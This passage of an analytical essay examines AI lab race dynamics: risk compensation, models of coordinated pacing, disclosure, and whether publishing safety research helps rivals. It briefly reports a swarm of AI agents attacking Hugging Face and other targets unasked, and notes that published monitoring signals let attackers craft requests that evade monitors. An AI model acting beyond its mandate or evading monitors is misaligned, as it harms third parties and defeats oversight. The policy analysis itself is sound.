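| 1.4 to 1 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 to 1 | 61% | 61% | 78% |
| 4 to 1 | 37% | 61% | 78% |

In this model, safety research does the most good in the most sensitive contest, which is also the most dangerous without it. The labs there are at their limit from the start, so every improvement in safety knowledge makes them safer. In the least sensitive contest, the labs start out more cautious and use each improvement to increase capability.

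Labs also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. In the single-lab case with k = 1, if a new method raised S from 2 to 3 and the lab's behaviour stayed the same, the chance of survival would rise from 61 to 72 percent. But a lab that judges the method correctly increases capability from 1 to 2, and the chance falls to 51 percent. If the lab overrates the method and believes S is 4, it increases capability to 3 and the chance falls to 37 percent. If it underrates the method and believes S is only 2.5, the chance stays at 61 percent.

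A cautious lab could therefore do harm by exaggerating its results, even when the results are real. Tests that reveal a model's dangers have the opposite effect, because they can lead a lab to hold back without making any system safer to push further. Much technical safety research similarly helps developers agree on how large the risks are. That matters most for the developer who sees the least danger, because that developer can press ahead while all the others wait.

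### Evidence from roads and racetracks

Nobody has measured risk compensation among AI labs, but economists have studied it among drivers since Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars lead people to drive less carefully. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) examined American seatbelt laws from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a seatbelt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

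If belted drivers had become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Anderson and colleagues found little evidence of this, although a few of their alternative calculations suggested it. The fall in deaths was also larger four or more years after a law took effect than in its first year, which suggests that drivers did not take more risks as they slowly noticed that their cars were safer.

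*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) found that two other safety devices, airbags and antilock brakes, had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. It suggests that drivers used the added safety to make faster trips.

The evidence for compensation is stronger in motor racing. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, became more reckless as their cars became safer. The effect is easier to detect in racing because researchers can compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather, as Sobel told Insurance Journal in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and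 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which means drivers offset the entire gain.

The difference probably arises because going slightly faster can win a race but saves an ordinary driver only a few minutes. Frontier labs are more like racing drivers in this respect. They also endanger people outside the contest, as racing drivers sometimes do. Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

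Yet people in a competition don't always respond to a change in risk. In the AI race experiment, the two groups that faced maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent behaved alike. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. This group chose unsafe development more often, but after the first round the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for opponents' previous actions and who was ahead. A modest safety improvement may therefore change a lab's behaviour less than the models predict, if the lab responds more to its rivals than to the size of the danger.

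## Can faster safety progress lead rivals to slow down?

In the models of risk compensation, labs respond to better safety by moving faster or building more capable systems. Most of those labs make this choice once and cannot react to what their rivals then do. Real companies can pause, watch one another and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives firms these options and finds that faster safety progress makes it easier for them to hold back together.

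In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once its capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

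The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, when the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed g. If they are level but already above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is so far behind that they would lose too much by waiting. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader stops at the most profitable moment to let it do so.

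### When holding back pays

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. With a discount rate of r, profits that start at 1 a year are then worth

pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard λ. A hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate does, so

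racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing. (If the hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. The paper calls this the effective hazard.)

If α − β is 0.05 and time is measured in years, racing firms' profits grow by 5 percent a year. When g is 0.5, firms that pace give up half of that growth, so pacing is worthwhile only if racing carries a hazard of at least 2.5 percent a year. If faster safety progress raises g to 0.8, firms that keep to the threshold can move at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, so they give up less growth and the required hazard falls to 1.0 percent.

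Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did in response. Above it, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing may be one too. Consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. By keeping to the threshold for a short time, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. This is more than it would lose if both firms slowed, because its rival keeps gaining on it. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when

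λ > (1 − g)α

The table shows the outcomes when α is 0.10 and β is 0.05.

| Hazard while racing | Equilibria when g = 0.5 | Equilibria when g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% a year | Racing only | Racing only |
| 1.5% a year | Racing only | Racing and pacing |
| 3% a year | Racing and pacing | Pacing only |
| 6% a year | Pacing only | Pacing only |

Where pacing and racing are both possible outcomes, both firms prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a firm has a small lead and a starting profit of 1. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to it. Slowing down until its rival catches up is worth 0.370 if both then pace, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing.

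### Why racing can survive

The table assumes that the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. Both cutoffs then fall towards zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress always ends the race. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing safer, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. If the hazard grows gently enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

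For example, suppose α and β stay the same, the discount rate is 10 percent, capability is measured in years of full-speed progress, and each unit above the threshold adds 0.4 percentage points to the annual hazard. At g = 0.5, the model gives an effective hazard of 2.2 percent, and racing is the only equilibrium. At g = 0.8, the effective hazard is 1.1 percent, and pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both are still equilibria at g = 0.99.

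Safety progress still helps firms that keep racing. Their chance of disaster over 20 years falls from 33 percent at g = 0.5 to 15 percent at g = 0.8, and to less than 1 percent at g = 0.99.

### What a lab's publications could change

The paper treats g as a fixed rate that neither firm can raise, and the threshold keeps rising at the same rate while they pause. Treating g as the result of a lab's publications is therefore a generous interpretation. Published research raises g only if others would not have done the same work anyway. If researchers need ever stronger models to make progress on safety, as Anthropic argues, a pause could also lower g. Because the model always has two firms, it cannot show what happens when the lab that speeds up safety research is an extra competitor.

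The effect also depends on whether the research produces a steady flow of results, which would raise g, or a single discovery, which would raise the threshold once. A single discovery can lead firms that have already passed the threshold to pause. With g = 0.8 and a constant hazard of 3 percent, firms that are level with each other will stop and wait if they are no more than 3.8 units above the threshold. Firms 5 units above it would keep racing, but a discovery that raised the threshold by 2 units would lead them to pause. At g = 0.5, firms would wait only if they were no more than 0.6 units above the threshold.

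Research that makes systems above the threshold less dangerous discourages pacing, because it makes racing more attractive and does nothing for firms that stay at the threshold. At g = 0.5, cutting the hazard from 3 to 2 percent leaves racing as the only equilibrium. This is another example of risk compensation, though the model otherwise favours restraint.

Firms that pace still turn all safety progress into capability, because they advance exactly as fast as the threshold rises. Unlike the labs in the earlier models, they do not go past the threshold, and each can respond if the other does. Faster safety progress therefore lowers risk by moving firms from racing to pacing. If firms are already pacing, it only lets them advance faster.

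Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe a case in which making existing systems safer encourages firms to stop. They suppose that the technology remains dangerous even after development ends. A firm then stops once the proportional profit gain from further progress falls to

(increase in hazard from further progress) / (discount rate + current hazard)

Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and each unit of progress adds 2 percentage points to the hazard. If the current hazard is 30 percent, the firm stops when the gain from another unit falls to 5 percent. If safety research has cut the current hazard to 10 percent, the firm stops when that gain falls to 10 percent. A firm that gains 8 percent from another unit would therefore continue when the hazard is 30 percent but stop when it is 10 percent, because it has more to lose when the hazard is lower.

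### Can rivals see each other slow down?

Pacing works only if a firm finds out soon enough when its rival has stopped pacing. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm keeps new models secret for a fixed time before releasing them. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has sped up, and then races permanently. The longer models stay secret, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival reacts.

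With g = 0.5 and a hazard of 3 percent, pacing can last if firms reveal their models within about 2.9 years. If profit growth, hazard and discount rates were all ten times as high, which may be closer to the pace of the AI industry, the limit would be about three and a half months. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long models stay secret, though joint racing is also possible in this version.

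In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and only further development is dangerous. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the hazard equals the proportional profit gain from a firm's own progress. Stopping there is worthwhile for one firm because its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If firms learn of each other's stopping too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

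Trust matters as well as transparency. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm might be reckless and never stop. In their numerical example, with time in years, a race leads to disaster after one year on average. If news of a stop takes two years on average, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 percent, neither firm ever stops.
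- Between about 9 and 17 percent, willing firms may stop together at once, or both may race to disaster.
- Above about 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out. At 50 percent, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most about 4 percent.

Little trust is needed in this example because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. But trust doesn't stop a reckless firm, which races until a disaster happens. If each firm really has an even chance of being reckless, at least one of the two will be reckless three times out of four.

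Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can even do harm by keeping both firms from stopping. Suppose each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, they can still stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.6 years.

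A lab that publishes its safety work but hides its internal capabilities therefore provides only part of what pacing requires. Its research may mean that labs lose less by pacing, and its reputation may persuade rivals that it would be willing to stop. But neither the lab nor its rivals can be sure that the other has slowed down.

Labs have begun to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer view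 of where the company stands.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures. Pacing requires this kind of mutual disclosure, but the measure, which is based on pretraining loss, is incomplete. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore keep to a limit on pretraining loss and still make its models much more capable.

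### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He was concerned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

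Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that those governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei reported in November that they had started work. Evaluators address secrecy directly because they can see a model before its release. A company's reports about itself are a weaker substitute. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points to Amodei's admission that Anthropic still chooses what its reports leave out.

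Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that three leaders of rival labs, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, endorsed Amodei's position the same day. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the labs' situation as one in which each gains by racing, whatever the others do. The endorsements fit a more hopeful case, in which each lab would slow down if it expected the others to. But a lab can endorse a slowdown without slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call for a slowdown was a bid for rules that would protect them from competition.

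Some labs have since taken more demanding steps. OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its own training. Disclosure matters because rivals cannot respond to a slowdown they don't know about.

Other executives rejected coordination. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks each lab already has the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks market forces are enough. In the model's terms, they believe the hazard is high enough, or safety progress fast enough, for firms to pace without an agreement. But firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A disaster would also harm the public, so the public would want firms to slow down at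 hazards the firms would accept.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race. The pacing profile requires a large concession from a leader, which has to let its rival catch up. Amodei, by contrast, says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. An agreement that preserved the leaders' advantage would give companies further behind less reason to join.

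The same difficulty arises between the US and China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's objection that America cannot pause because China won't. Amodei partly agrees, saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In the example of the firm with a small lead, letting the rival catch up helps the leader only if the rival then agrees to slow down. Whether American labs would gain by letting Chinese labs catch up therefore depends on what the Chinese labs would do next.

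## What if the published research also makes rivals more capable?

A lab that publishes its research can help rivals catch up even if they have agreed to nothing about what they do next. If a method makes models both safer and more useful, a rival that adopts it also gets a better product and may reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, partly because "capability" has two meanings. It can mean what a system can do, or how reliably people get what they want from it. Successful safety research improves reliability almost by definition, and reliable models are easier to sell. Some safety research also requires giving systems new abilities. For instance, a system that learns human values from examples has to understand people well.

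### RLHF and interpretability

RLHF, which trains models on people's judgements, is the most disputed case. Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work at OpenAI, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers had to build the simple method before they could study how it fails. Christiano also thinks that other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway and that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, which would mean that publishing RLHF gave rivals little.

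A critic in the comments replies that RLHF turned a language model into ChatGPT, which prompted Google and Microsoft to race. The critic guesses that ChatGPT's release brought human-level AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and credits RLHF with at least half of the product's impact. Christiano guesses that the release brought it forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that it looked commercially unviable. This would be good evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were much worse, but it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

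There is less evidence so far that interpretability research does harm. The best-known example involves Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns it has already seen. That work helped inspire H3, a design meant to be more efficient than the one behind most language models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argues that H3 itself is unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer, but concludes from the episode that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. According to a reply to the case study, no real capability advance is known to have come from interpretability research, let alone one that still helped as models grew.

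The lack of harm so far may only mean that the tools are still weak. A tool good enough to expose deception inside a model could also help engineers find out why the model fails at some tasks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is developing "intentional design", which uses interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. This could both remove dangerous tendencies during training and make training more effective.

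Publication can help attackers too. If a company monitors its models for certain internal signals and those signals become public, an attacker can look for requests that don't trigger them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore advises researchers to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, but rejects restrictions on interpretability research as a whole. Open publication also lets more people find mistakes and build on the results, which matters in a field with few reliable methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether gains in performance are a problem.

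### When does the leak outweigh the safety gain?

Gan's model of the takeoff period offers a way to weigh the two effects. Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × exp(−S)

where F is capability and S is safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of using systems at that level, and k is the danger of each step up.

Suppose a lab publishes a finding that adds an amount a to every lab's safety knowledge. At a given capability and pace, the hazard is multiplied by exp(−a). But the finding also speeds up research, which brings each capability level forward and ends the takeoff period m months sooner. Each month saved adds V, the value of a month, to the cumulative hazard H. Together the two effects give

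new H = exp(−a) × (H + mV)

This is lower than the old H only if

a > ln(1 + mV/H)

When three labs race at full speed, V is 0.083 and H is 1.39. A dual-use finding then lowers risk if it adds more than 0.058 to safety knowledge for every month it saves, enough to cut the hazard at each capability level by a little under 6 percent. Labs in the model normally learn that much about safety in about three weeks.

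This threshold barely changes if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, because V and H shrink together. It depends much more on how productive safety research is. If labs learned nothing about safety by waiting, V would be negative, and a faster takeoff would lower risk by shortening the time that dangerous systems are in use.

As a rough illustration, suppose the estimates for ChatGPT applied to the takeoff period and RLHF were fully responsible for ChatGPT's effect. To break even, RLHF would have to cut the hazard by 1 to 5 percent on Christiano's estimate and by 10 to 18 percent on the critic's. Their disagreement about timing therefore matters a good deal, but settling the question requires an estimate of how much safer RLHF makes very capable systems. The lost weeks also came years before any takeoff, when fewer people worked on safety, so losing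 them may have done less harm.

The calculation assumes that the finding speeds up every lab equally. If it helps only the labs that are behind, it doesn't advance the frontier, and the harm comes from a closer race. Suppose one of three labs is a year ahead of two equal rivals, and its publications let them catch up. In Gan's contest, its chance of winning the prize falls from 55 to 33 percent. All three labs also have more reason to hurry, because the commercial reward for arriving another month earlier rises from 2.1 to 2.5 percent of what the leader expects to own, and from 2.3 to 2.5 percent of what each rival expects to own.

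The laggards' own systems also become dangerous sooner. If each lab carries a third of the total hazard, a month's gain by one laggard adds about 0.028 to cumulative hazard, a third of what a month's gain by all three would add. That laggard also receives only a third of the safety benefit, so the break-even point stays the same before counting the extra racing. This holds only if the laggard uses both parts of the finding, and a company in a hurry may use only the part that improves its product.

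### Safety work that speeds up the lab doing it

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies this overlap inside a single lab. A regulator divides the lab's computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, starting from a split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe without delaying any capability level by more than 12 months. In the main case, customers can also lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

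The regulator has to choose how to split computing power between safety and capability research before finding out how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In three of them, computing power spent on safety also advances capability, at a fifth of the rate of computing power spent on capability research.

If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free after the takeoff period, the chosen split raises safety research to 14.5 percent by taking computing power from customers. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58.1 percent if safety work has no effect on capability, and to 58.7 percent if it also raises capability. By Gan's formulas, this effect on capability ends the takeoff period only about six days sooner, because extra computing power does little to speed up research.

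Yet not knowing about the overlap increases risk. Gan measures the increase as regret, the extra risk compared with the best split a fully informed regulator could have chosen. Regret reaches 5.9 percentage points with the overlap but never exceeds 0.3 points without it, even when the service limit is much looser.

A regulator who knew about the overlap could move still more computing power into safety without breaking the service limit, because faster progress gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the computing power they lose. By contrast, if safety research turns out to be half as productive as expected, the chance of catastrophe is 88 percent, but the chosen split is still the best one available. Knowing whether the overlap exists would therefore remove the regret, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9 points.

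The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the real one would be hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety, but it based that estimate on best-effort labels for a single week. The model also has only one lab and represents its rival as a 12-month deadline. The small direct harm in the model therefore cannot be generalized to published findings, which may speed up many labs at once and may improve research more than a little extra computing power would.

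### What if every lab published everything?

Leaked capability research may make races more dangerous. But in Gan's model of a race between three labs, the race becomes safer if every lab publishes every capability finding immediately, because all of them then work from one shared frontier.

Since each finding reaches everyone at once, no lab can get ahead, and research no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Sharing also changes how much danger each lab takes into account. A lab working separately gets all the benefit of its own earlier arrival but contributes only a third of the hazard. When findings are shared, one lab's faster research brings everyone's arrival forward a third as much as if all three labs had sped up, and raises the hazard a third as much. Each lab therefore weighs danger against delay as the whole industry would, and all three slow to the pace they would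 have chosen together.

| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race with private findings | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every lab publishes every finding at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In practice labs would probably slow down even more, because a lab that pays for research would share the benefit with rivals that had paid nothing. Gan leaves this effect out, so the slowdown in the table comes entirely from the danger. The model also treats catastrophe only as a loss of control over AI, so it does not count the harm that criminals or hostile governments could do with the published findings.

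The result is fragile, partly because it assumes that labs publish immediately. A lab that delays publication can stay ahead for as long as the delay lasts. In Gan's contest, a six-month lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent, while a one-month lead raises it only to 35 percent. Short delays may therefore do little harm early on. But near the end of a full-speed takeoff, labs cover half of the capability scale in three months, so even a three-month delay could hide most of the dangerous progress.

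Labs would also be tempted to keep their best work private, since a lab that did so while its rivals published everything would have their findings as well as its own. Openness therefore needs enforcement, as a speed limit does, and it may be harder to check because inspectors can count chips more easily than unpublished ideas. Tracking how much computing power a lab uses for safety would not help, because it would not show what the lab had found.

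Foreign labs that read the published work without contributing would have the same advantage. Gan leaves them out, and notes that sharing only among domestic labs would require a way to block foreign access. If a foreign lab could win the prize this way, the domestic labs would again have a reason to race, this time against it.

A single lab cannot produce this effect, even on a small scale, by publishing its own capability research. Its rivals could combine its findings with their private ones and keep competing, so frontier capabilities would advance faster.

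### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader could instead share some of its discoveries with a rival that agrees to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies such a deal between two states.

In each period, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits. Eventually, one discovery will be transformative AI, which rewards the winner and harms the loser for the rest of the game. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

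The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, though it gives up some of its advantage. Both face fewer accidents because only one state does research and the other receives technology its rival has already tested.

If the laggard is too close, it would rather try to overtake. If it is too far behind, the leader has little to fear from a race and won't share. In one of the paper's examples, only a gap of exactly two discoveries works:

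| Gap between the states | Would the laggard accept? | Would the leader share? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

Higher stakes can make a deal possible. In this example, the leader shares only because it fears losing. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter, the leader would rather race than share, though the laggard would accept a deal at any gap.

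The gap doesn't always have to be intermediate. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may share no matter how large its lead, just to keep the laggard from causing one. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both states race at every gap.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology with it works. While the leader pays, its lead grows, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing before it falls that far behind. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can collapse before it begins. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise.

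According to Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, these bargains do not require perfect monitoring by either side. When the laggard can do research in secret, a deal can survive if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are frequent or costly, since an accident would also expose the secret research. When the leader can hide its discoveries, the two states can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them. This sometimes works, but an honest leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

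The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, which the treaty and alliances both help explain. Some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, which suggests that the shared technology also helped weapons programmes. One of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

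A similar deal between AI companies would be harder. The model has two players, but in practice a third lab that refused to take part could overtake both. A company that stopped frontier research would also lose the customers and staff it needed to resume the race if the leader broke the deal.

### Choosing what to publish, and for whom

A lab can publish selectively without any agreement, as long as it can tell which of its findings are dangerous to share. It may need to withhold very few. Suppose a lab has six findings that each add 0.01 to safety knowledge, and one of them would also end the takeoff period a month sooner. Publishing all six lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.2 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the lab withholds that one.

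It is hard to tell in advance which findings are dangerous, and a lab cannot take one back after publishing it. Because a few findings probably account for most of the harm, a long run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one is safe. New evidence for an established result is safer to publish than a new explanation of how models learn, which could suggest better designs. A lab that is unsure can first show a finding to a few trusted researchers elsewhere, though criticism will then come more slowly and fewer people will be able to build on the work. Secrecy also benefits a lab commercially, so outsiders may doubt that it is withholding research for safety.

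Conditional publication, in which rivals get a finding only if they accept limits or adopt safeguards, gives the lab some influence over how they use it. But it excludes companies that refuse any conditions, and those may be the ones that most need safer methods. A lab therefore does better to share its safety findings with everyone and attach conditions only to findings that improve performance, when it can separate the two. This is sometimes possible in interpretability research, where a lab could publish a test for deception without the insight into training that led to it. It is hardly possible with RLHF, because the same training method improves both safety and performance.

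## How much safety research has passed between labs in practice?

A lab's published safety research lowers risk only if rivals use it and would not have done the same thing anyway. Economists have measured how much firms in other industries gain from one another's research, but no comparable estimate seems to exist for AI safety. The available papers, technical reports and company policies show plenty of borrowing between labs, but few cases in which it clearly changed a rival's product.

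### How economists separate learning from rivalry

When one company does research, another may gain by learning from it and lose because its competitor now has a better product. The second company's profits reveal only the net effect. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separate the two by measuring how close American firms are to one another in technology and in markets. Firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in markets if they sell the same kinds of product. Each firm then has two totals, in which "research" means the other firm's accumulated research spending:

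technology pool = sum over other firms of (closeness in technology × research)

rivalry pool = sum over other firms of (closeness in markets × research)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer maker is close to a chip maker in technology (0.8) but not in markets (0.1), while a rival computer maker uses different technology (0.2) to sell to the same customers (0.9). If the chip maker spends $10 million more on research, the first firm's technology pool grows by $8 million and its rivalry pool by $1 million. If the rival spends the same amount, the pools grow by $2 million and $9 million. Say the first firm's value rises by $3.6 million in the first case and falls by $2.6 million in the second. Then each dollar in the technology pool must add 50 cents to the firm's value, and each dollar in the rivalry pool must remove 40 cents.

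Research spending also rises when an industry is booming, which would make neighbours' research look more useful than it is. Bloom and colleagues therefore use changes in federal and state tax incentives, which affect firms' research spending but have little to do with their prospects. They find that firms gain much more by learning from each other's research than they lose to competitors' research. The total return to society from research is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for it (roughly 55 percent against 21 percent). *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extends the data to 2015 and finds that spillovers were about as large as in the 1980s, and that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4.

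The method would fail for frontier AI, mainly because the labs are too alike. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official, Ryan Baasch, as counting at least five frontier labs. Five labs make only ten pairs, and nearly every pair is close in both technology and markets. If both neighbours in the example had scored 0.9 on both measures, the data would have shown only the difference between the two effects, not the size of each.

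The data needed to measure these spillovers are also missing. Safety researchers publish papers and blog posts but seldom file patents, and labs rarely report what they spend on safety. No tax credit rewards safety research alone, so researchers have no equivalent of the tax changes that Bloom and colleagues used. A company's market value also doesn't reflect catastrophes that were avoided.

The ratio of 3 or 4 from other industries cannot be applied to safety research either, because it counts every improvement in a rival's productivity as a benefit, including capability spillovers that may make an AI race more dangerous. A large spillover in the economists' sense could therefore accompany either higher or lower risk.

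### From publication to a rival's model

Case histories can at least show how far a piece of research spread. A citation from another lab shows that someone there knew of the work, and a replication shows that the lab thought it worth spending resources on. But the research could have made a lab's deployed model safer only if the lab used it in that model.

Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, have one of the best-documented histories. A neural network tends to spread each concept over many neurons, so single neurons are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the neurons' activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so researchers can often tell what each feature responds to. In autumn 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team and a group outside the large labs, Cunningham and colleagues, published results on small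 language models within weeks of each other.

Rival labs soon applied the method to their own models. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and that summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A year later, OpenAI researchers used the method to find features in GPT-4o that became active when training on bad advice in one narrow area made the model misbehave in others.

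This was a serious replication on a model OpenAI sold, but it doesn't show that OpenAI shipped a safer model as a result. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler tools at spotting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on them. Sparse autoencoders had spread quickly, but their value for safety remained uncertain. Anthropic also shares credit for the method with Cunningham's group, which didn't need a frontier model.

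Training on written principles spread further into products. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. In a further stage, a model judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and these judgements replaced human ones about harm. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, states in its December 2024 technical report on its released model DeepSeek-V3 that it used the constitutional approach with the model's own votes as feedback. The benefit it reports is higher scores in subjective evaluations, so the method may have improved the product's quality more than its safety.

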